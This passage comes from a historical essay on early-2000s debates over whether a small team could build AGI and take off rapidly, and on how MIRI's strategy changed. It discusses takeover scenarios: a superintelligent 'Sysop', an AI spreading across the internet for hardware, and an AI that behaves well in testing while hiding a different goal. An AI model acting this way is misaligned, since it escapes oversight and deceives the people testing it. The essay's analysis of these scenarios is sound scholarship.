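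Yudkowsky said he did not want to copy the brain, which he called a "completely crap design". People with billions of neurons regularly fail the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A better design might need far less computation. His best example, from 2013, was the chess program Deep Rybka 3.0. It was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of the estimate for Kasparov's brain. But Deep Rybka could only play chess, while the brain does many other things with the same hardware. The dispute was over whether a program could reduce the computation needed for general reasoning by a similar amount.

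Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity. Seven billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ operations a second, perform about 10²⁶ in total, which no small project could match. But most people aren't scientists, and scientists sleep, deal with bureaucracy, spend years learning what others already know, and have to explain their ideas to each other in words. After these deductions, he suspected that "a moderately well-funded project" might be able to buy as much effective thinking power as civilization was applying to the relevant problems.

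He did not put numbers on the deductions. For a project that could afford 10¹⁶ operations a second, the deductions would have to multiply to a factor of ten billion. If one person in a thousand does relevant research, and spends a quarter of their time on it, that gives a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 2.5 million would have to come from waste inside people's heads and in the communication between them, which is possible but a lot to accept on suspicion alone.

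Even if machines had a large advantage over people, that need not favor any particular team. "Lots of people have those machines in their basements," Hanson said. A small team would need a design that got much more out of the same chips, so the argument for a small team would again depend on the missing insights.

### A confusing problem

Yudkowsky made his most direct argument for a small team when someone asked about government secrecy. He said people know why building a star would be difficult, because they would have to collect an enormous amount of hydrogen. Building a mind feels very difficult too because they have no idea how to do it, but that shows only that they are confused. Once someone clears up the confusion, he argued, the remaining work might be modest.

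Yudkowsky thought more staff and computers would help with a task like gathering hydrogen, but that clearing up a conceptual confusion called for a few sufficiently bright researchers who could follow their own ideas without owing anyone a progress report in two years. He thought governments had been very bad at supporting this sort of work in AI, partly because the most senior people in the field had often reached their positions "by having failed to build it for the longest period of time". He also said that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, but not twice as much progress.

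Yudkowsky put great weight on ability. When Hanson said that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job, Yudkowsky replied that a firm first needs very smart people to teach. He suggested to the trading firm hosting the debate that it would fall in the rankings if it hired people with IQs thirty points lower and trained them for the same jobs. Hanson answered that people who do well at one mental task do tend to do well at others, but that this doesn't prove there is a single ability that someone could build into a machine.

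A few people may well clear up confusion better than a large department can. But not knowing how hard a problem is gives no reason to expect it to be easy, and a problem can still take a lot of work after somebody understands it. Fermi knew how his nuclear pile would behave, but his team still had to stack 57 layers of bricks. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected AI to take this kind of work too. He wanted brilliant people to design it and a large crowd to test and debug it.

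### The projects people could see

The team in Yudkowsky's scenario resembled what he called the "wannabe" AGI projects of the day. People on the mailing lists knew several of these projects. Goertzel had run Webmind, a New York start-up that closed in 2001, and had then started Novamente with some of his former colleagues. The entrepreneur Peter Voss had his own company, Adaptive AI. Cyc was a long project that took more than a few people. Lenat had been building it since 1984, with staff who entered much of its knowledge by hand.

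Hanson and Yudkowsky did not give a headcount or a budget for any of these projects, but the Institute's own plans were more specific. It hoped to start with one or two developers, and in the original plan Yudkowsky allowed himself "probably a month or two" to write a first skeleton AI, which he expected to redesign afterward.

He was struck by how little the existing projects took from each other. Teams might import a published software library, but they tended to write their own code and used very little of what other teams' programs had learned. He compared the projects to species, which share genes only among their own members. An AI project that used only published work and its own code seemed to lose almost nothing, whereas a country that stopped trading would suffer badly.

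Hanson thought this was typical of early-stage research. The inventor of a new kind of car could ignore filling stations and repair shops because there weren't any, but once a car industry existed, manufacturers had to fit in with the rest of it. In a written reply four days after the debate, he added that most AI researchers were collecting and implementing small insights, not trying to build AGI, and that academia discouraged large team projects because small improvements to a big system are hard to publish. If he was right, AGI projects were small because of how research was funded and rewarded, and their size was weak evidence of what the problem required.

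Much of the expectation probably came from these companies, where a handful of programmers worked on their own code, apart from everyone else. But none of the companies had succeeded, so they can't have been the source of the confidence that such a team would. That confidence came from the arguments about the brain and the missing insights, and above all from Yudkowsky's belief that he had begun to understand intelligence.

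By 2013 Yudkowsky was a little less sure that AI projects would stay so separate. The variety of incompatible approaches still impressed him, but open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared what they found. He wrote that this, together with Hanson's argument, had moved him "significantly" toward thinking that a world of many AIs trading improvements was "not completely unthinkable".

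## Who disagreed at the time, and what did they predict?

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed that individuals would supply the breakthrough ideas for AI, but he did not think they could do much with those ideas on ordinary computers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He expected researchers to publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer. A government might also seize the ideas, as he said had happened with cryptography work in the 1970s.

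Hibbard posted the critique to SL4 and another mailing list on 9 May 2003. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, and that only wealthy organisations would run them. He expected companies to build AI to pursue profit, and governments to want political and military power from it. He therefore called for a broad public movement to push for regulation, and for an agency to monitor AI development. The Institute had written that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right.

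Yudkowsky replied the next day with a list of six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. One was that an AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, since everyone has much the same theory. Another was that there would be no "first" AI, because everyone's systems would improve at about the same rate. Yudkowsky was worried about "AIs that go FOOM", not about a powerful organisation's program that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve itself.

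Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He thought people with enough computing power might "brute-force AI" without understanding what they were doing. This would take a lot of hardware and very little insight, almost the reverse of the basement scenario. He mentioned it as a way to destroy the world by accident and did not say how likely he thought it was.

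Hibbard protested that several of the six assumptions were not his. But he insisted that nobody had kept an important algorithm secret for long, and that powerful organisations would get the algorithms essential for intelligence.

On 23 May Goertzel, whose message survives in a reply by Hibbard, suggested that the key disagreement was about speed. Regulation and peer review would have time to work if people approached AI gradually, but not if a radical insight sent one system into a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring. Speed explains much of the argument about regulation, but it doesn't settle the one about hardware, because a slow takeoff could happen on cheap computers and a fast one on a machine that only a government could afford.

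Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to come years or decades after them. He thought nobody was making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience, and that doing so would require much faster computers. He saw some chance that the first intelligent machines would be hidden from the public, but thought they probably wouldn't stay hidden for long in a country full of whistle-blowers. He could imagine that once machines began to surprise people, there would be a federal project like the one that built the atomic bomb, with a budget comparable to total US defense spending.

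Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce. Three days later Hibbard posted a draft. It required any machine that could learn and perform at least N operations a second to start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, which was 25 times the speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer then among the fastest in the world. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked too many of them together, and stop working unless inspectors had certified the site.

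Hibbard wrote that machine intelligence was overwhelmingly likely to appear first in a facility like the Earth Simulator's, although "we all love to root for the little garage-shop operations". He listed the alternatives as wild cards: Goertzel's Novamente might reach human level on only 10¹¹ operations a second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some geniuses.

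Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he wanted to know how it would enforce its design without governments. These were reasonable questions, since the Institute opposed regulation and hoped to write the first AI itself.

### UberTool and Engelbart

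Hanson made the most detailed case against the expectation that a small team would build AGI. He and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated the question from June to December 2008. They later collected the posts as a book.

Hanson expected rapid growth but doubted that one team would capture most of the gains. He extrapolated from the jumps in growth that came with the first humans, farming and industry, and estimated that the next jump would bring an economy that doubled about once a month, which is some 4,000-fold growth in a year.

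On 12 November Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company named UberTool. People use tools to make other tools, and now and then a set of tools improves together especially fast. UberTool's founders have picked out such a set and plan to spend millions on it. They will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements for their own toolmakers, until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three such bursts of improvement in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

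The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. He led a skilled team that did this for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few teams can have had a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically more productive, even at improving tools.

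Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should believe that a small team of AIs could do what UberTool planned if UberTool's plan was not believable.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to outrun the world. He attributed this to a low k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Engelbart's software could make text easier to edit, but it could not help with the hard part of writing or inventing, which happened in people's heads. If Engelbart overestimated the effort spent fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% was really 2%. Even a tool that makes a team 50% more productive, and leads to further gains of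 10% and then 1%, leaves the team only about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to outrun a world with a thousand times as many brains.

The outside world also supplied most of what Engelbart used, including his chips and electricity. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own work yields an overall gain of 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this limit because it could do the thinking itself, and so take over more and more of the work it depended on.

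*Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 LessWrong essay, accepts Yudkowsky's account of why Engelbart did not take off but argues that part of it applies to AI as well. It gives the example of a programmer who spends 5% of her time looking through code. A perfect search tool would make her only about 5% faster. Similarly, if intelligence comes from many parts that share the work fairly evenly, an AI that greatly improves one of them will gain little, and it will have to improve nearly all of them to become many times faster.

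### Could one team stay ahead?

A few days after the UberTool post, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a market gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round makes it easier to win the next. It shrinks if firms buy from each other, share standards or can copy what their rivals do. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

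Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output goes back into improving the competitor. He gave the most weight to recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

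In December, Yudkowsky described what he took to be Hanson's view of the most likely path for AI, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it. On this path, many specialized AIs would trade knowledge and skills with each other, and the whole economy would speed up. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because an AI that could do biology research as well as a person would need a whole mind behind that skill, and such a mind could learn other jobs too. He compared this to an economy, which would almost certainly be able to make light bulbs if it could make toasters.

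Yudkowsky also argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, if each saw an apple for the first time, would in effect form their ideas about it in different languages. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games for a new program, but not a ready-made understanding of chess. Changes to an AI's source code would be at least as hard to sell. He concluded that each AI's improvements would mostly stay inside it.

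He was describing the AI of 2008 accurately, but people can share progress without moving thoughts from one program to another. They can publish a method, sell access to a program, hire a rival's programmers or steal the rival's whole program.

Yudkowsky also argued that a very short lead could be decisive. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, so Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to make them, with one succeeding a day before the others. If its emulations run at 10,000 times human speed, they do more than a year of work in the first hour. If they use that year to speed themselves up tenfold, they do more than a decade of work in the second hour.

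This scenario takes place in a world that already has nanotechnology, and therefore extremely fast computers. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology itself might arrive gradually. A machine that makes 90% of its own parts still needs the other 10% from elsewhere, so countries in a race could reach each stage at about the same time. The same argument could apply to an AI that does 90% of the work of AI research. Whether a day's lead is decisive depends on how much the leader still needs from everyone else.

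### Content or architecture?

Hanson doubted a sudden lead was likely, partly because he thought a mind's strength came mostly from its content. A team can stumble on a new architecture, but it has to gather content piece by piece. In 2008 he defended Lenat's Cyc, whose staff were to type in knowledge until the program had enough to read and learn on its own. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought.

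Yudkowsky was scathing about Cyc. He proposed replacing every English name inside a program with random letters to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge existed only in the minds of people reading the words. He said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it and it ran on a computer the size of a moon.

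Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word turned into a random string. He thought researchers should develop whatever weak abilities might lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might be a good start, he thought, but "we just don't know."

Yudkowsky's good argument against typing facts into a computer does not show that content is unimportant, because a program might learn an enormous amount without anyone entering it by hand. A reader who posted as luzr raised this possibility in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He suspected that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and that its makers would already have optimized it well. The mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned numbers, and the AI might understand its own network as poorly as people understand their brains.

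If luzr was right, a program with full access to its source code might find little worth rewriting. He accepted that it might still design a better successor. But he complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to "just sit down in the cellar and think", when it would need to run experiments to learn anything new.

### The pile and the keyhole

Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's use of past growth rates. He argued, as he had on the SL4 mailing list in 2002, that people had produced that growth without redesigning their brains, whereas a seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements.

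Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, and that it fit poorly with the history he knew. It seemed to predict that the largest jumps in growth would follow changes in how people think, such as writing and science. But the jumps that came with the first humans, farming and industry were of similar size, and writing had hardly caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him, and admitted that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought of major innovations. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next speedup if such changes had not caused the earlier ones.

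In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), Yudkowsky compared AI to Fermi's nuclear pile. One more layer of bricks could raise k, the neutron multiplication factor, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, so a physicist who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 might have caused a disaster in the middle of Chicago. Yudkowsky argued that a steady increase in ability could likewise have little effect for a long time and then an enormous one. He called the analogy inexact, because neutrons do the same thing over and over, while an AI has to find a new improvement each time.

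One reader thought the story favored Hanson, because Fermi had used a theory to predict which layer would matter, and in this debate Hanson had the established theory while Yudkowsky was warning that theories can go wrong. Another reader replied that Hanson had only extrapolated roughly from a few historical events. Both readers seem right. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the example in the same way.

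Yudkowsky went further in *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that self-improvement should either fade out or run away, and that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would let an AI pass through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole. To show what happens when gains feed back into further gains, he used the equation for compound interest:

dy/dt = m·y

Here y is the AI's ability and m is its growth rate. y grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/m years. That is about 35 years if m is 0.02 a year, one year if m is 0.7, and a day if m is 250. As a later commenter pointed out, the equation contains no keyhole, because nothing in it separates slow growth from fast.

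Yudkowsky argued that people could keep up with only a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably fall outside it. He told a reader named Phil that one can estimate how small a target is without being able to predict a path, as with an asteroid that might hit Earth. Phil answered that an AI does not start at a random speed. People would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and even afterward the AI would depend on the human economy for parts. Phil's answer is a good reason to expect warning before a takeoff, but it is less useful for predicting what happens once AIs do most of the research.

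### Better off as an accountant

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, argued against an overnight takeoff by considering how an AI could best improve itself. In *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), he estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science. If their models of the mind were improving as fast as computer chips, each person contributed one part in 30,000 of that progress, and a single human-level AI would contribute about the same. Hall concluded that the AI would do much better to get a job as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

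Hall argued that an AI could not profitably build its own chips later, either. It might get better at making them, but so would Intel, and an AI that tried to improve itself alone would keep falling further behind the market.

He also calculated what he considered an upper bound. In this scenario, all 30,000 researchers create AIs as good as themselves, resign, and spend their salaries on servers to run the AIs. Hardware gets cheaper and the software improves at a similar rate. The AIs' capacity more than triples every year, which transforms the world over years rather than overnight, and after ten years they do the work of about five billion people.

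Hall thought many stories of overnight takeoff were circular, because they seemed to assume superhuman ability at the start of the process that was supposed to produce it. He argued that the hardest part of programming is deciding what a program should do and how to organize it, which takes a whole mind. If an AI without a whole mind could easily make software much better, programmers would already have tools that made them drastically more productive, but in 2009 they had seen only steady progress.

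The charge is fair against any story in which a weak program rewrites itself into a genius. It is less fair to Yudkowsky, who expected the fastest part of a takeoff to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. But his argument also required that AI to do far more work than one researcher. On Hall's figures, it would have to work 30,000 times as fast as a person to match the field by itself. Yudkowsky thought it might get the necessary hardware by spreading across the internet or by renting more cloud computing. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, he thought that was a considerable speedup. Hall had assumed that such an AI would do one person's work with the hardware it had, and would have to pay for more hardware.

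### The vote at Jane Street

In a 2011 debate with Hanson at Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson disagreed. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward.

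Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and thought people could probably learn little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates. The result is even weaker evidence than he suggested, because 20 fewer people voted the second time. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7, so it may be that nobody changed sides and some people on each side became undecided or left early.

The motion also left out most of the basement expectation, so someone who expected a vast government laboratory to take over the world could have voted for Yudkowsky. Hanson's own conclusion addressed the expectation more directly. He thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural innovation so powerful that it could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

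A commenter on the debate suggested that a secretive organisation could get ahead and stay ahead if it was as large and well funded as the US National Security Agency. Neither man had defended this view. The commenter saw Google, Apple and Facebook as milder cases, because they kept trade secrets and gradually built up know-how that others lacked.

### The rival predictions

The participants rarely gave dates or prices, but they did commit themselves to different pictures of who would build powerful AI and how.

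| | Who would build it | At what cost | How openly | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A small team with a few deep insights | Little: an ordinary processor or a midsize computer cluster | The team keeps its main insights private, and the AI's improvements stay inside it | Hours or weeks |
| Hanson | Many firms and researchers, probably with brain emulations first | No figure, but the accumulated work of a large community | Ideas leak, and firms trade with each other | The whole economy doubles about every month |
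| Hibbard | Individuals have the ideas, and corporations or governments build the most powerful AIs | Computers that cost about $5 billion | Secrecy is possible but probably brief | Years or decades after the first intelligent machines |
| Hall | A whole field of researchers, and AIs that trade with everyone else | For his upper bound, the salaries of 30,000 researchers | AIs buy and sell in the general market | Capacity at most roughly triples each year |

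Hibbard's figure of $5 billion is exactly a million times the price of his desktop computer, and he probably chose it for the contrast rather than as a precise estimate. His prediction would have been about as accurate if the computers had cost $1 billion or $50 billion.

Hanson predicted that brain emulations would come first and that no single team would gain a decisive lead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a retrospective on the debate, notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation, which makes the first prediction look less likely. The second prediction doesn't depend on the first, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018.

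Yudkowsky was unusually specific about what would count against his view. In December 2008 he wrote that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability even though it could not really modify itself. He thought this was unlikely and said it would count against his view to some degree. He ruled out such an AI then passing the level of a very smart human, becoming mildly superhuman, and continuing to improve smoothly, all without understanding its own workings.

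## What did people do because they expected it?

If a small group could end the world with a program, it mattered a great deal which group finished first. The Singularity Institute came to believe that a careful team should try to win, keep its best ideas from careless rivals, and work out how to make an AI safe before it had a working one. It did not hold all of these views in 2000, when its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, which would mean that caution only delayed a good outcome.

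### Safety before code

Yudkowsky soon gave more thought to what could go wrong, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he tried to show how to design a Friendly AI. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI being limited or believing something false, because such a solution might work well at first but would fail later. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

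Yudkowsky saw no good reason why such an AI, once past the human level, would not quickly become superintelligent. He expected it to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would stop anyone from attacking or torturing anyone else. Each person could take a six-billionth share of the solar system or stay on Earth. The AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop, based on the likely consequences. Hibbard's later question about taking over the world therefore had some basis, although in this scenario the AI would be in charge rather than the Institute.

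Yudkowsky did not think anyone could stop the technology. In his chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He warned that people who panic about one danger can run into a larger one. They might choose a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, and a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk, over a definite 20% risk. The first option carries an overall extinction risk of about 86%. The numbers in his example were only an illustration, and nobody knew whether a small team's Friendly AI would carry a risk closer to 20% or to 90%.

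In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described turning against his early plans. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw what it would have done, to the extent that the proposals were coherent enough to do anything. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge, and he now believed that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him. Even in 2001, when he already accepted that Friendliness was a problem, he had not felt that failure could really happen. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready to write code." He explained that this was hard to say because people in the field gave credit for programs, or at least for a start-up that was about to write one.

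The change made it harder for the Institute to win the race it still believed it was in, because it now had to solve an additional problem before it could build anything, and its rivals did not. A commenter on the 2008 essay argued that a team that solved Friendliness first was unlikely to win, because he expected that to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He also thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. Judging by a reply that addresses him as Shane, he was Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. The reply was that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that the outcome will be good, which is fair but doesn't help a team finish first.

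### Private insights and superhero mathematicians

A team that couldn't work faster could still keep its research private to avoid helping rivals. Yudkowsky spoke of keeping insights private at Jane Street in June 2011. His colleagues had explained the reasoning that February in an interview with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jasen Murray and other staff told him that their mission was to make sure somebody built Friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI. Publishing knowledge that would help people build AGI in general could therefore work directly against that mission.

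Karnofsky was skeptical. He thought a group with unique insights into AGI ought to be able to develop harmless products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. These would earn it money and prestige, and force it to measure itself against something other than its own intuitions. The staff disagreed, though they were still discussing the question among themselves. Whether or not such products were a good idea, an organisation that keeps its best work private can't easily show outsiders that the work is good, and may also find it harder to judge for itself.

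The Institute was still far from building anything. It spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky, who earned about $80,000, was writing two books on rationality. Other staff were trying to publish in academic journals or thinking about how a program could keep changing its own code without changing its overall goal. The staff said a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the Institute had the right groundwork and team.

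The belief that a few exceptional people could solve the problem also influenced how the Institute spent its time. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become its executive director, explained in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) why it had done more to build a movement than to do research. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of smart, altruistic people who cared about the risk, large enough to include some "potential superhero mathematicians". To find them, the Institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit and supported the website LessWrong, and Yudkowsky wrote a Harry Potter novel about rationality that attracted mathematicians and computer scientists around the world.

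### Karnofsky's objections

Muehlhauser was answering *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), published two months earlier, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built a superhuman AI and had a formal argument, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people, that the AI was Friendly. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the Institute then switched it on.

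His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people get no feedback along the way. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, who had pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. Sometimes the proof is wrong, and sometimes it is right but uses the wrong definition of "secure". Wei Dai expected a proof that an AI was Friendly to be even more error-prone, and researchers would not have decades to improve their methods.

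Karnofsky preferred to begin with what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then take the best action itself. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a general AI of this kind could help people study Friendliness and test their ideas safely. He also doubted that AI would reach general intelligence in one jump. If specialised programs changed the world first, theories from 2012 might be useless by the time anyone needed them. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

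He also had doubts about the organisation, which had few impressive achievements or endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of human extinction, but that if it did, it would increase the risk.

Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about the organisation and agreed that its arguments were often vague. He also agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build, but thought not trying was worse, because the result would almost certainly be an unfriendly AI. He argued that building only tools would not solve the problem, since agents are more powerful and somebody would want that power. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

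He added that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a hard takeoff. Machines would eventually do most tasks, and they might not do things people liked. If plenty of hardware was available when the software arrived, the number of AIs could go from one to ten billion as fast as people could copy the software, even without an intelligence explosion.

This is a good argument for employing experts on AI risk, but a much weaker one for having them build the AI. A Friendly AI would not stop the seventh team either, unless it became powerful enough to do so before that team finished. The Institute would need a large lead, and it thought a small team could get one mainly because it expected a hard takeoff.

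### The October 2013 conversation

Karnofsky continued the argument in October 2013, after the Institute became MIRI. He met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, published a transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

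Yudkowsky said that civilization was not handling Friendliness and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of waiting thirty years until some AGI project was about to destroy the world, then bringing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would have to be careful from the ground up, but said it did not necessarily have to be "in MIRI's basement".

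Amodei imagined the components coming from elsewhere. He asked the others to suppose that, perhaps within ten or twenty years, someone had built a system that could see as well as the human visual cortex. He added that "probably in practice it will be Google". Google would charge for it, and customers could use it to fly a plane or guide a robot. Its makers would have trained it statistically, without fully understanding what went on inside it. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it into a Friendly AI.

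Yudkowsky was basically happy to use a learning system as long as its algorithm was well understood and it only perceived things and made no decisions, though he was not sure he could do very much with it. He thought he might be able to reuse parts of a big system that other people had built, but probably not its overall design. He expected commercial AIs to stay well below human levels of abstraction. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". This worried him because such a system would look very different from one designed for safety.

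When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of connections, had lost out, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were much less mysterious than the old ones, and that people were now happy to have systems with transparent internals. Yudkowsky was right that researchers wanted theory, but Steinhardt better understood where the field was going.

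Much of the conversation was about testing. Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles and which at first can do so only by making people happy. After it does this ten thousand times, its programmers conclude that it is safe. Later it becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, and it covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI was strangely brittle. They argued that the world changes all the time, so a program that coped so badly with change would fail long before it became a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its behavior and not its goal.

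The example would be just as worrying in a large company as in a small team, because the worry depends on whether there would be smaller failures first. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. He did not expect one, because he thought the problems of a self-improving AI would appear only after it had gone "Foom". Karnofsky expected many opportunities to test AIs along the way, and thought researchers should leave the hardest problems until they had better AI to help them.

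Karnofsky also thought that Friendly AI was too hard for any team that Yudkowsky picked and trained himself. He thought it needed a diverse community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should try to turn it into a field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could see a way for everyone to learn how to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning how to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that 10% of the work was giving the AI the right goals and 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so most of what an open field learned would also help careless builders.

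This was probably the best argument for secrecy in the conversation, but it applies only if knowledge is the main thing builders lack. If they also need a great deal of money and hardware, open research does not put AGI within everyone's reach. Karnofsky pointed out that governments had sometimes taken control of dangerous technologies while people agreed on what was safe. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand AGI.

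Muehlhauser thought it was quite reasonable to ask how a nonprofit team could build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an AGI. Yudkowsky said he did not really think in those terms. He saw the problem and tried to pull resources toward it. This explains why he kept working, but not how the team could finish first, which the strategy depended on.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2018, according to Timelines, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which much of its research would stay private to prevent misuse. Yudkowsky's colleagues had already been secretive in 2011, before they had developed most of the ideas they wanted to protect. By 2018, MIRI had a new research program to protect and a larger budget, partly from cryptocurrency donations.

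The following details come from a chronology that a commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) produced with an AI research tool. The program began in 2017. MIRI hired software engineers and looked for an alternative to the usual machine learning methods, one that would make an AI's thinking transparent from the start. It worried that safety insights might also help people build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without constantly censoring themselves. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, reported limited progress and said senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach.

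Most of the work is still private, so outsiders have little to go on besides MIRI's own verdict, which was clear enough that the organisation changed its focus. MIRI had once called regulation unnecessary. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wanted governments to make an international effort to suspend frontier AI research, and wrote that without one an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". It still supported some technical research, but now focused on informing policymakers and the public.

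### Did MIRI really plan to build it?

Wei Dai reopened the argument in 2025 because he thought MIRI's plan had been bad even on the evidence available at the time. He had objected to it since 2004, when he suggested that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of AI and looking into ways to make people more intelligent.

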